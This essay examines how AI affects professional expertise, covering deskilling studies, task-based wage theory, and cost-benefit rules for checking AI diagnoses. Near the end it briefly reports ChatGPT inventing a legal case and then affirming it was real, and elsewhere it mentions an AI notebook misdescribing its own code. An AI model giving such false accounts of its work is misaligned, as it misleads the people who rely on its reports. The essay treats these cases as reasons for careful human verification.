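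Most of the evidence that AI narrows skill gaps comes from short, well-defined tasks. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng et al. (2023) asked developers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster, and differences between participants suggested that such tools could help people move into software careers. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reviews studies of call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing, in which less experienced or less skilled workers tended to gain most. These gains may depend on continued access to the tool. The paper also describes a study of consultants who used AI for data-science tasks outside their training and lost the extra ability when they lost access.

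The same review reports an exception that supports amplification. In Kenya, business advice from GPT-4 helped small-business owners who were already doing well and worsened the results of those who were doing badly. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) offers weaker evidence. In its trial with 96 Google engineers, those who spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI, but hours of coding are only a rough measure of skill. Ma and colleagues cite research in which AI narrowed differences in skill when time was short and widened them when time was unlimited. Huang and colleagues' formal model also predicts amplification, because the employer gains most from workers who are good at checking.

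The argument for replacing experts with a model is strongest when the model is given all the relevant facts. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians who used it, so the clinicians added nothing measurable on those written cases. But in a hospital, someone first has to examine the patient and collect the facts, and the trial doesn't show that a hospital could manage without the people who do this.

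All three effects can occur in the same company. Suppose an expert completes 80% of tasks correctly alone and catches 60% of the AI's errors, while a novice completes 50% and catches 10%. The earlier formula, *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *w*, gives their success rates when they delegate.

| AI's own success rate | Novice | Expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 40% | 43%, by delegating | 80%, by working alone | 37 points |
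| 75% | 76% | 87% | 11 points |
| 98% | 98% | 99% | 1 point |

In the second row, the expert sees that the AI is bad at the task and does it by hand, but the novice can't tell and delegates anyway, so AI widens the gap between them. At 75%, AI narrows the gap, although the expert is still clearly better, and at 98% the expert adds almost nothing. In the same company, AI might narrow the gap on routine bug fixes and widen it on the worst incidents. Studies of short, well-defined tasks therefore provide little evidence of how AI affects the value of someone who investigates.

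### Which part of the job goes

Pay depends on how many other people could do the job, as well as on success rates. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation's effect on an occupation depends on whether it removes the tasks that need the most expertise or the least.

Their theory makes two main assumptions. The first is that someone who can do a difficult task can also do the easier ones, but not the reverse. The second is that each job is a bundle of tasks, and the worker has to do all the ones that machines don't. Professionals file their own travel claims, for example, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

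If a machine does the easier tasks in a job, the remaining work requires more expertise on average. Fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If it does the hardest tasks, more people can do what remains, so employment rises and pay falls. Both predictions describe pay and employment relative to the rest of the economy.

Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over.

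| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work lost to computers | Basic bookkeeping, one of the easier parts of the job | Checking stock records and computing prices, among the harder parts |
| Typical work that remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing |
| US employment, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
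| Typical hourly pay after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

To test the theory more widely, they compared descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 and linked them to pay and employment in 303 occupations. They measured how much expertise a task requires by the words used to describe it, counting a word as expert if it is rare and used almost entirely in one field. Relative pay tended to fall and employment to rise in occupations that lost expert tasks, while the opposite tended to happen in those that lost inexpert tasks.

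Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the accounting clerks. Computers may have made them so productive that employers needed fewer of them, whether or not the job had become harder to enter. Autor and Thompson exclude this from their model by assuming that when a service becomes cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that their total spending rises. The data also cover forty years of mostly older technology, so they can support the mechanism but can't show which tasks AI will take.

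### The engineer who loses code writing, and then diagnosis

Suppose an engineer spends 60% of the week writing code and 40% finding out why things fail, and agents then take over the coding. If coding was the easier part, the job has become more like the accounting clerk's, and the engineer's pay should rise. Colleagues who relied mainly on their coding skills may no longer qualify for the job.

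The number of jobs also depends on demand. Four people can now produce as many changes as ten did before, because the remaining work takes 40% of the time. All ten keep their jobs only if the company wants two and a half times as many changes. If it wants twice as many, it needs eight people.

Writing code is the expert part of some jobs, though. For a freelancer who builds simple websites, code may have been the only part clients could not produce themselves. Once a language model writes the code, many people can do what is left, such as choosing a layout and uploading photographs, so fees should fall as more of them offer the service. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) makes the general point that one technology can raise the barriers to elite occupations while making other work more accessible.

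If agents also become reliable at diagnosis, the shop's engineer will still ask colleagues what they need, approve spending on servers and explain delays to customers. More people could do this job, so it should pay less, even if there are more such jobs. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give the same prediction for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks, all of them expert, except that pay may also stay flat. This prediction assumes the company still wants a separate person for the remaining tasks. If it gives them to a manager or another agent, the engineer's job disappears.

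### What a forwarded answer is worth

An engineer can also stop diagnosing problems before AI can do it reliably, by passing on a chatbot's answer unchecked. The client then gets nothing better than they would by asking the chatbot directly.

The expert in the earlier table raises the success rate from the AI's 75% to 87% by catching and redoing its mistakes. If a wrong diagnosis costs the client $10,000, those 12 points are worth $1,200, and a client would reasonably pay for an hour or two of checking. An expert who forwards the AI's answer unchecked leaves the rate at 75% and adds nothing on this measure. If the AI succeeded 98% of the time, the careful expert would add only 0.96 points, worth $96. Checking would still be worth paying for if a mistake cost $1 million, because the same improvement would be worth $9,600.

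Forwarding can add a little value in other ways. The expert may ask a better question, or paste in logs that the client can't access, and supplying those logs is already part of an investigation. The client can also hold a professional responsible for a bad answer, as the courts did with the lawyers who cited invented cases. But a client who pays for a professional diagnosis usually assumes that somebody has checked it, and will probably stop paying once they learn that nobody has.

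Experts' fees therefore depend increasingly on their ability to find the AI's mistakes, and regular delegation might weaken that ability.

### Learning a skill with AI

Shen and Tamkin tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once, though over half had at least seven years of coding experience. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks and could search the web. Half of them, chosen at random, could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete, correct solutions. All participants then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

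The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15% of the available marks (the paper gives the difference as 17%). The gap was largest on debugging questions. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The AI group was not reliably faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

The programmers without AI probably learned more because they ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors, such as a warning that the program had prepared an operation but never run it, forced them to work out how Trio behaves.

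The way people used AI was closely related to their scores.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or confirm the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
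| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who handed the debugging to the assistant learned least and took longest. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach. Someone already struggling would be more likely to keep asking the assistant to fix things, so relying on it may not have caused the low scores.

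The trial has other limits. It lasted about an hour, and the researchers paid a flat fee and told participants to work as fast as they could, so participants had little reason to study the library. Someone who needed Trio for a job might go back and learn it. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions the popular reading of the trial as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. The claim about speed is wrong, since the AI group was slightly faster on average. The trial does provide fairly good evidence that people can complete a task with AI and learn less from it. It came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had little to gain from this result.

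The early test runs also showed how hard it can be to stop people from delegating. In the first, 35% of participants barred from using AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter of participants still used it after explicit warnings.

Two other studies suggest that the effort people make matters more than whether they use AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available, then alone again. Those who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more. After accounting for that effort and initial ability, how often people asked for help made no detectable difference.

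*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who belonged to teams at two elite programming competitions. Ordinary users may be replacing practice with AI, while the elite competitors may be using it to supplement their practice. The study was observational, so the slower improvement could instead be because users who were losing interest practised less and relied more on AI.

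### Losing a skill already learned

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off.

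The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This decline would be worryingly fast if AI caused it, but the patients also changed. The later group was slightly younger and included more men, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, they could not adjust for everything. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what they found.

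The number of examinations in the study also rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that a heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. He also doubts that doctors with such long experience could lose real skill in three months. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, so the doctors may not have been busier overall, and a change in the patients is more likely.

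With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. If the patients were comparable and the AI helped, the doctors' own skill must have fallen a lot. It seems at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would explain part of the drop in both groups.

Even if the drop is real, it may not mean that doctors lost ability. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise spotting growths less and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study "to generate hypotheses rather than to provide definitive conclusions".

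*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
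| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. AI helped only the less experienced doctors, who had already been finding more polyps than the experienced group, so this wasn't the usual case of AI helping weaker performers catch up. They may have found more because some of them overestimated the size of polyps or inspected more carefully.

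The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so vigilance could drop while doctors use AI and recover after they stop. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a small loss, especially because some of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase. A third study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in detection when they worked without AI. An editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal, though doctors can improve over three years for many reasons.

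The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence that experienced professionals lose skill is much weaker than the evidence that people learn less when AI does a new task for them. Neither kind of study followed people who spent years delegating whole investigations. Spotting a polyp is also a quick visual judgement, so these results may not apply to someone who no longer gathers evidence or forms hypotheses.

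### What hiring figures show

If employers need fewer beginners, some future experts may never get the chance to learn. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report found few signs of a wave of layoffs. It attributes the gap to people employers never hired and names AI as a possible cause.

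The gap of 1.5 million depends on the assumed trend, unlike the fall of 700,000, which is a count. In a hypothetical economy with 50 million white-collar jobs, growth of 1% a year would produce about 53.1 million jobs after six years, and growth of 0.5% would produce about 51.5 million. Changing the assumed growth rate by half a percentage point can therefore create or remove a gap of about that size.

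Other causes are plausible. Many technology and finance companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, so they had reason to slow hiring even without AI. The share of US jobs that were open peaked at 7.5% in March 2022 (Irwin 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). That was eight months before ChatGPT's release, so AI chatbots can't have started the decline.

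The latest figures are slightly more encouraging. The job openings rate rose from 4% in December 2025 to 4.6% in October 2026, and the increase was largest in finance and professional services, fields that Irwin describes as vulnerable to AI. But the rates of hiring and layoffs hardly changed. Employers spend little on an opening until they hire someone, so the increase is weak evidence of a recovery.

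Even if AI did cause the missing jobs, researchers would need data on pay as well as employment to tell whether expertise had lost value. In Autor and Thompson's theory, falling employment with rising pay suggests that AI has removed the easier tasks and made the remaining expertise scarcer. If pay also falls, weaker demand is a better explanation. To identify AI as the cause, researchers would need to compare similar jobs that differ in how much of the work AI can do, and track pay and hiring by level of experience.

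### Could models become better checkers first?

If AI soon checks diagnoses better than people do, the loss of human skill may not matter much. Few people regret that engineers can no longer calculate logarithms by hand. Allan Tucker, another researcher quoted by the Science Media Centre, sums up one side of the colonoscopy debate as "who cares if more cancer is identified". The other side, he says, is the worry that an unsupervised AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale. A third expert, Catherine Menon, adds that a cyberattack could cut off hospitals' access to AI, and they would then need doctors who can work without it.

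A model that checks another model also needs independent evidence. Suppose one model gives a wrong diagnosis 20% of the time and a second catches 80% of those errors, so 4% of all diagnoses are wrong and go uncaught. If both models rely on the same outdated wiki page, the second may catch almost none of the errors that page causes. Giving the second model access to the live system would help more than using a smarter model.

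For bugs that an agent can reproduce and test, models will probably become better than most engineers at checking, if they aren't already, before any loss of engineers' skill does serious harm. Human skill is likely to matter for longer in investigations where someone has to notice that a record is missing, question a colleague or decide that the original question was wrong. Models still fall short of professional standards on much of this work.

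The greater risk is that companies stop training beginners. Experienced engineers will be available for decades, and there is little evidence that they forget their skills quickly. But a company that stops training beginners in 2026 will have no home-grown engineers with five years' experience in 2031. In METR's measurements, the length of task that models can handle doubles every few months. Even at one doubling every seven months, it would double more than eight times by 2031. That trend may not last, but it makes it reasonable for the company to bet that AI will do the work those engineers would have done. If the bet fails, the company will need years to train replacements, and its competitors may be trying to hire the same experienced engineers.

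## Which checks are worth their cost?

An engineer who has just received a diagnosis from a model has to decide whether to spend an hour checking it. The check pays when

(1 − *a*) × *c* × *H* > *V*,

where *a* is again the AI's chance of success, *c* the chance that the check catches an error, *H* the harm avoided by catching it, and *V* the cost of the check.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the diagnosis has a 35% chance of being wrong, the two-hour check finds 70% of errors, and acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes 40 hours of people's time. The check then saves 0.35 × 0.7 × 40 = 9.8 hours on average, so it is well worth doing. If a wrong diagnosis wastes only two hours, the check saves about half an hour on average and isn't worth doing, although a ten-minute look at a graph might be.

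The formula in Huang and colleagues is stricter because it accounts for the time needed to redo the work after catching an error and the chance that the second attempt fails. If redoing the diagnosis takes three hours and succeeds 75% of the time, catching an error is worth 40 × 0.75 − 3 = 27 hours, and the check saves 6.6 hours instead of 9.8.

Engineers rarely know the error rate, but they can calculate how high it must be for a check to save time. If a wrong diagnosis leads to a 40-hour failure, a two-hour check that finds 70% of errors saves time on average when more than 2 / (0.7 × 40), or about 7%, of such diagnoses are wrong. An engineer who can't say whether the rate is 20% or 50% can still be fairly sure it is above 7%.

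The 40 hours must include everyone's time. If the engineer would personally lose only five of them, a two-hour check saves the engineer just 1.2 hours on average, so a self-interested engineer will skip it.

The rule also helps to decide when to stop checking. If the first check finds nothing, the chance that the diagnosis is wrong falls from 35% to about 14%. A second, independent check of the same quality would still be worthwhile, because it would take two hours and save 3.9 on average. A third would save only 1.3 hours, less than the time it takes. These savings depend on the checks being independent, since reading the same explanation three times is hardly better than reading it once.

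### Before asking the model

The checks below are in the order an investigation needs them. Most are professional practice, and the evidence for them is indirect.

The engineer should first reproduce the fault. According to Google's handbook, every bug report should include a way to do this, though the advice is based on experience rather than a trial. An engineer who hasn't seen the code fail can't tell from an error-free run whether the repair did anything. The debugging accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected have this weakness, because running the code was often the only check.

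Repairs to intermittent faults take more test runs to verify. If a fault appears in one run out of five, a useless repair will still produce ten clean runs in a row 11% of the time. Getting that chance below 5% takes 14 runs. Some outages can't be reproduced at all, so the engineer has to rely on logs and graphs from the time.

The next step is to write down a suspected cause, and what evidence would support it, before seeing the model's answer. This check has more experimental support than the others. People who decide before seeing the AI's answer are less likely to accept a wrong one. O'Brien and colleagues also cite evidence that an AI's explanation can make people rely more on its answer whether or not the answer is right, so asking the model for a justification doesn't replace this step.

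The trial by Everett and colleagues found no clear advantage in answering first, but the AI in that trial was usually right and had all the facts. Writing the note also takes only a few minutes. In the invented case, if it raised the engineer's chance of catching a wrong answer by just five percentage points, it would save 0.35 × 0.05 × 40 = 0.7 hours, or 42 minutes. The engineer should keep the note out of the prompt so that the model doesn't simply repeat it.

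### Testing the diagnosis

A diagnosis is usually a chain of claims, and each needs its own evidence. Suppose a model tells an analyst that sales fell because a price rise drove customers to a competitor. For this to be true, the price must have risen before sales fell, and customers must have seen the new price, stopped buying because of it, and gone to the competitor. If each of these four claims has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 66%. The analyst should ask for the record behind each claim and open it.

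Opening the record matters because a summary can misdescribe it. Ma and colleagues studied 20 professionals, and none noticed that a notebook described steps its code did not carry out. Marking the doubtful parts of an answer may not help much. O'Brien and colleagues mention a study in which highlighting the words a model had generated with lower probability did not change programmers' behaviour.

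GPT-5 lacked part of the evidence for about half of its correct diagnoses in Cloud-OpsBench's shop, which strongly suggests that models leave gaps in the chain of evidence. None of the research covered here has tested whether teams that demand evidence for every step have fewer failures.

Evidence that fits the diagnosis may fit other explanations equally well, so the analyst also needs a prediction that would be false under those explanations. Suppose the most likely alternative to the price rise is a fault in the checkout page on one brand of phone, and the two explanations start out equally likely. A chart of total sales shows a fall in either case, so the probability of each explanation stays at 50%. A chart of sales by device could show a fall limited to that brand. If this pattern has a 95% chance of appearing when the checkout is faulty and a 5% chance when the price rise is the cause,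 seeing it raises the probability of a faulty checkout to 95%.

The case for this check rests mostly on logic, but some evidence suggests that people make it too late. O'Brien and colleagues describe a study by Gu and others of 22 professional analysts who were verifying AI-generated analyses. The analysts first asked what the tool had done, then asked whether the result made sense in the data once something looked off. If a wrong answer looks fine, an analyst working this way may never ask the second question. One study found that the common habit of inspecting data by eye worked as a check, but another found that it made people overconfident in incorrect results. Writing down the expected result beforehand should make a quick look at the data more useful, because the analyst then knows what would count against the diagnosis.

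### Limiting the damage

The remaining checks are meant for when errors get through. Keeping a change small makes a mistake easier to find, though it doesn't make the change more likely to be right. Suppose five repairs each have a 4% chance of failing. If a team releases them together, there is an 18% chance that at least one will fail, and the team must then work out which one failed or undo all five. If it releases them one at a time, there will be just as many failures on average, but the team will know which repair to check.

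Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that merges with more commits were much more likely to need a follow-up fix. This fits the advice to keep changes small, but large changes also tend to be difficult, so splitting them up may not reduce faults. Keeping changes small is still mainly a professional habit with a good rationale.

A staged release sends the change to a small share of users first and extends it if nothing goes wrong. If 5% of customers receive a faulty change and the team notices within the hour, the other 95% never see it. The team has to decide beforehand which measurement would make it halt the release, such as a fall in completed orders. A one-hour stage can't reveal a fault that appears only under rare conditions. Microsoft's defective gateway fix caused no trouble for months, and the online shop's retries would also have looked harmless on a quiet day.

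Being able to undo a change, for example with a tested revert, reduces the harm from a mistake, so the earlier checks are worth less. If a revert cuts the 40-hour failure to four hours, the two-hour check saves only one hour, which is less than it takes. An engineer working on a page layout that anyone can restore in a minute is right to check less than one about to delete customer records.

Reverting doesn't find the original cause, however, and some actions can't be reverted. A court filing can't be released in stages, and withdrawing a report doesn't undo what a client has already done because of it. Nearly all the checking therefore has to happen beforehand. The same is true when an agent may delete part of a live system, so somebody should approve that step in advance.

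### Sign-off, disclosure and delay

Organisations often respond to failures with rules that apply to everyone. The most obvious is senior sign-off, the subject of Amazon's disputed rule. Suppose 20 junior engineers each make three AI-assisted changes a day, and four senior engineers must approve them all. At 20 minutes per review, each senior engineer spends five hours a day reviewing. Cutting each review to five minutes reduces that to an hour and a quarter, but leaves enough time only to read a change, not to investigate whether it addresses the right cause. Reviewers of agents' code already tend to comment less as they gain experience.

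The rule can also make the juniors less careful. In another invented case, juniors catch 60% of the AI's errors and a senior reviewer catches 40% of the rest, for a total of 76%. If the juniors relax because someone else will check, and catch only 20%, the total falls to 52%, which is less than the 60% that careful juniors would catch without a reviewer. The size of this effect in practice is unknown, but some of the workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues said that checking wasn't their job.

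Sign-off makes more sense where a failure would be expensive. If one change in ten affects payments or customer data, reviewing only those changes, at the full 20 minutes each, takes each of the four seniors half an hour a day. The juniors should have to attach their evidence, because a reviewer can open a graph in a minute but might need an afternoon to find the right one.

Requiring people to disclose AI use takes almost no effort, but it doesn't tell a reviewer much. When most changes carry the label, the reviewer can't give all of them special attention, and the label doesn't distinguish an answer that somebody tested for two hours from one that nobody read. Disclosure can also hurt honest employees. In the experiments that Tangermann describes, supervisors trusted employees much less when they disclosed AI use. Clients and courts may still have good reason to want to know whether AI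 was used. A colleague would find it more useful to read what the author checked, such as "database processor at 100% from 14:05, normal again after we paused the report". The author can write that sentence whether or not AI was involved, and a reviewer can easily verify it.

A forced delay gives people time but no evidence. In an experiment cited by O'Brien and colleagues, people had to engage with the task before they saw the AI's answer. This supports a form that asks for the engineer's own hypothesis before the chatbot opens more than it supports a rule that holds every change for an hour. A three-minute form for each of the 60 daily changes would take three hours of staff time a day, and people would soon learn to fill it with stock phrases. A delay can do harm when the change repairs a live outage or closes a security flaw that attackers already know about.

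Making checks easier may help more than any of these rules. O'Brien and colleagues cite a finding that people rely more on an AI when its output is harder to check. Under the rule at the start of this section, the check on a two-hour failure was not worth two hours, but it would be worth 20 minutes. A company could cut the check to 20 minutes by putting the release log and the database graphs on one page, or by giving every engineer permission to read them.

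### Rewards can backfire

An employer could also reward workers for each success, or for the effort they spend on checking if it can observe that effort. Huang and colleagues examine both rewards. They find that a uniform reward for success affects different workers very differently. Rewarding checking leads more workers to verify and fewer to use AI in ways that harm the employer, though these effects again depend on ability.

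Their example from earlier shows why. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The weak checker's reliability is 0.15 and the strong checker's is 2. The table lists the employer's return after paying the reward. A worker who checks with full effort receives the whole checking reward.

| Worker, with the cost of doing the task by hand | No reward | 2 per success | Up to 0.5 for checking | Up to 0.8 for checking |
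|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checker, cost 3 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Weak checker, cost 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Weak checker, cost 1 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Strong checker, cost 3 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

The reward for success helps in only one row, where the worker responds by going back to doing the task by hand. In the first row, the worker still delegates without checking, and the employer pays extra for the same 65% success rate. The strong checker checks slightly more, but the improvement is worth less than the reward.

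The smaller reward for checking does no harm to any of these workers, but the larger one, 0.8, lowers the success rate in the third row. This worker used to do the task by hand and succeed 75% of the time. Offered the larger reward, the worker delegates and checks as hard as possible, but the check is weak and raises the AI's success rate only to 71%, so the employer pays for verification and gets worse work.

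Buying better AI can backfire in a similar way, as it did when the fast worker in the earlier section switched to an AI that was still less accurate than the worker. The model by Huang and colleagues also suggests that training in verification is often the cheapest way for a worker to reach the employer's standard, and that people who start with little skill gain the most. Raising the weak checker's reliability from 0.15 to 0.5 in the first row increases the employer's return from 4.9 to 7.2. The same increase for the strong checker adds only about 0.2.

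These figures leave out the cost of training, and they describe rational workers in a model, not real people. A real employer would also have to define checking in a way that is hard to fake. The Chinese company that required 200 chatbot queries a month got many pointless queries, and a bonus for every completed checklist would probably lead workers to fill in checklists without doing the checks. Paying for evidence that a reviewer can sample, such as a failing test written before the repair, would be harder to game.

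### Can a second model do the checking?

A second model costs little to run and repetition doesn't make it less careful, so by the rule it needs to catch only a small share of errors to be worth running. Whether it catches them depends on what it has to judge. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Proposals are hard to check because no program can run one to test whether it is a good idea.

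The proposals came from Claude Opus 4.6. For each prompt, four experienced researchers scored the proposals on a five-point scale, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. The researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussion and an estimated 77% of the time on the final set.

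The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, narrowly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues could not clearly distinguish the other models from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were at the frontier on general benchmarks for agents. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models.

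The comparison with people is only approximate. The 77% estimate often compares one researcher's score for one proposal with a different researcher's score for the other. Agreement was 83% when the same person had scored both, but only 50 of the 92 pairs could be compared this way. The researchers could also discuss and revise their scores, which probably helped them, because some disagreements came from a researcher misreading a proposal. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. When both proposals answered the same prompt, models may have given too much weight to how closely each one followed it.

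The instructions given to a checking model can matter as much as its ability. *SoundnessBench* (2026) measured how well models separate sound research proposals from unsound ones, using experts' judgements as the standard. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.3, an older model with 70 billion parameters, caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals and accepted all the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

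The simple rule doesn't account for false alarms. Suppose a checker with those two aggressive rates reviews 100 diagnoses, 35 of them wrong. It flags 19 of the wrong ones and 17 of the right ones. If an engineer needs three hours to reinvestigate each flagged diagnosis, all 36 take 108 hours. If each wrong diagnosis would cause a 40-hour failure, catching 19 avoids up to 760 hours of harm, so the checker is well worth using. If each failure would take only two hours, the checker saves at most 38 hours, far less than the time spent reinvestigating. The gentle prompt would raise no false alarms, but it would catch only about two of the 35 errors, and engineers might treat an unflagged diagnosis as approved.

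Asking a model whether its own diagnosis is right is an especially poor check. When the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real, it answered yes.

Checking a diagnosis with a different model is usually more useful than asking the same model again, especially if the second model gets the raw evidence and a narrower task. For example, an engineer investigating timeouts can withhold the first model's diagnosis, ask for the two most likely causes, and then ask which observation would distinguish them. If the suggested test is to pause a sales report for five minutes, the engineer can do that and see whether the timeouts stop.
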